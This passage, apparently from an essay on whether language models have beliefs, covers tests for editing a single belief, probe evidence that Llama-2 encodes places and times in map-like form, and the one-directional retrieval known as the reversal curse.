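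The condition that each belief have a separate state would be hardest to test fairly, because changing one belief should also change what follows from it. If researchers make a model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, its directions from the Colosseum to the tower should change too. A change that affected nothing else would look more like altering one memorised sentence than altering a belief. Researchers would have to decide in advance which of the model's other answers should change and which, such as the height of the tower, should stay the same. The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines stored facts gives some hope of learning which facts it relied on for a given answer, which is what we wanted to know about Inspector Clouseau, but it doesn't show that every fact has its own place in the weights.

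Some evidence suggests that language models represent information in maps rather than separate sentences. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the activations of Llama-2 models and could read off roughly where places were and when events happened. If a model used these activations as a map, changing one city's position in them would change its distance from all the others at once. Finding this effect in an experiment would be good evidence of shared, reusable structure and against the idea that the model stored each distance separately.

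The evidence about word-like parts is mixed. Models easily form new combinations of familiar words, and some researchers argue that networks can be fully compositional. But a model that has learned "A is B" can fail to produce "B is A", which would be surprising if it stored the fact as an inner sentence with two movable names. Suppose a model can say that Ann Smith wrote a certain song when asked about her, but can't name her when asked who wrote the song. A person with a poor memory for names can be in the same position, so the failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the belief. It does suggest that the model can retrieve the information in only one direction, and anyone who requires beliefs to be available for many different purposes would have to count that as evidence against the model having the belief.
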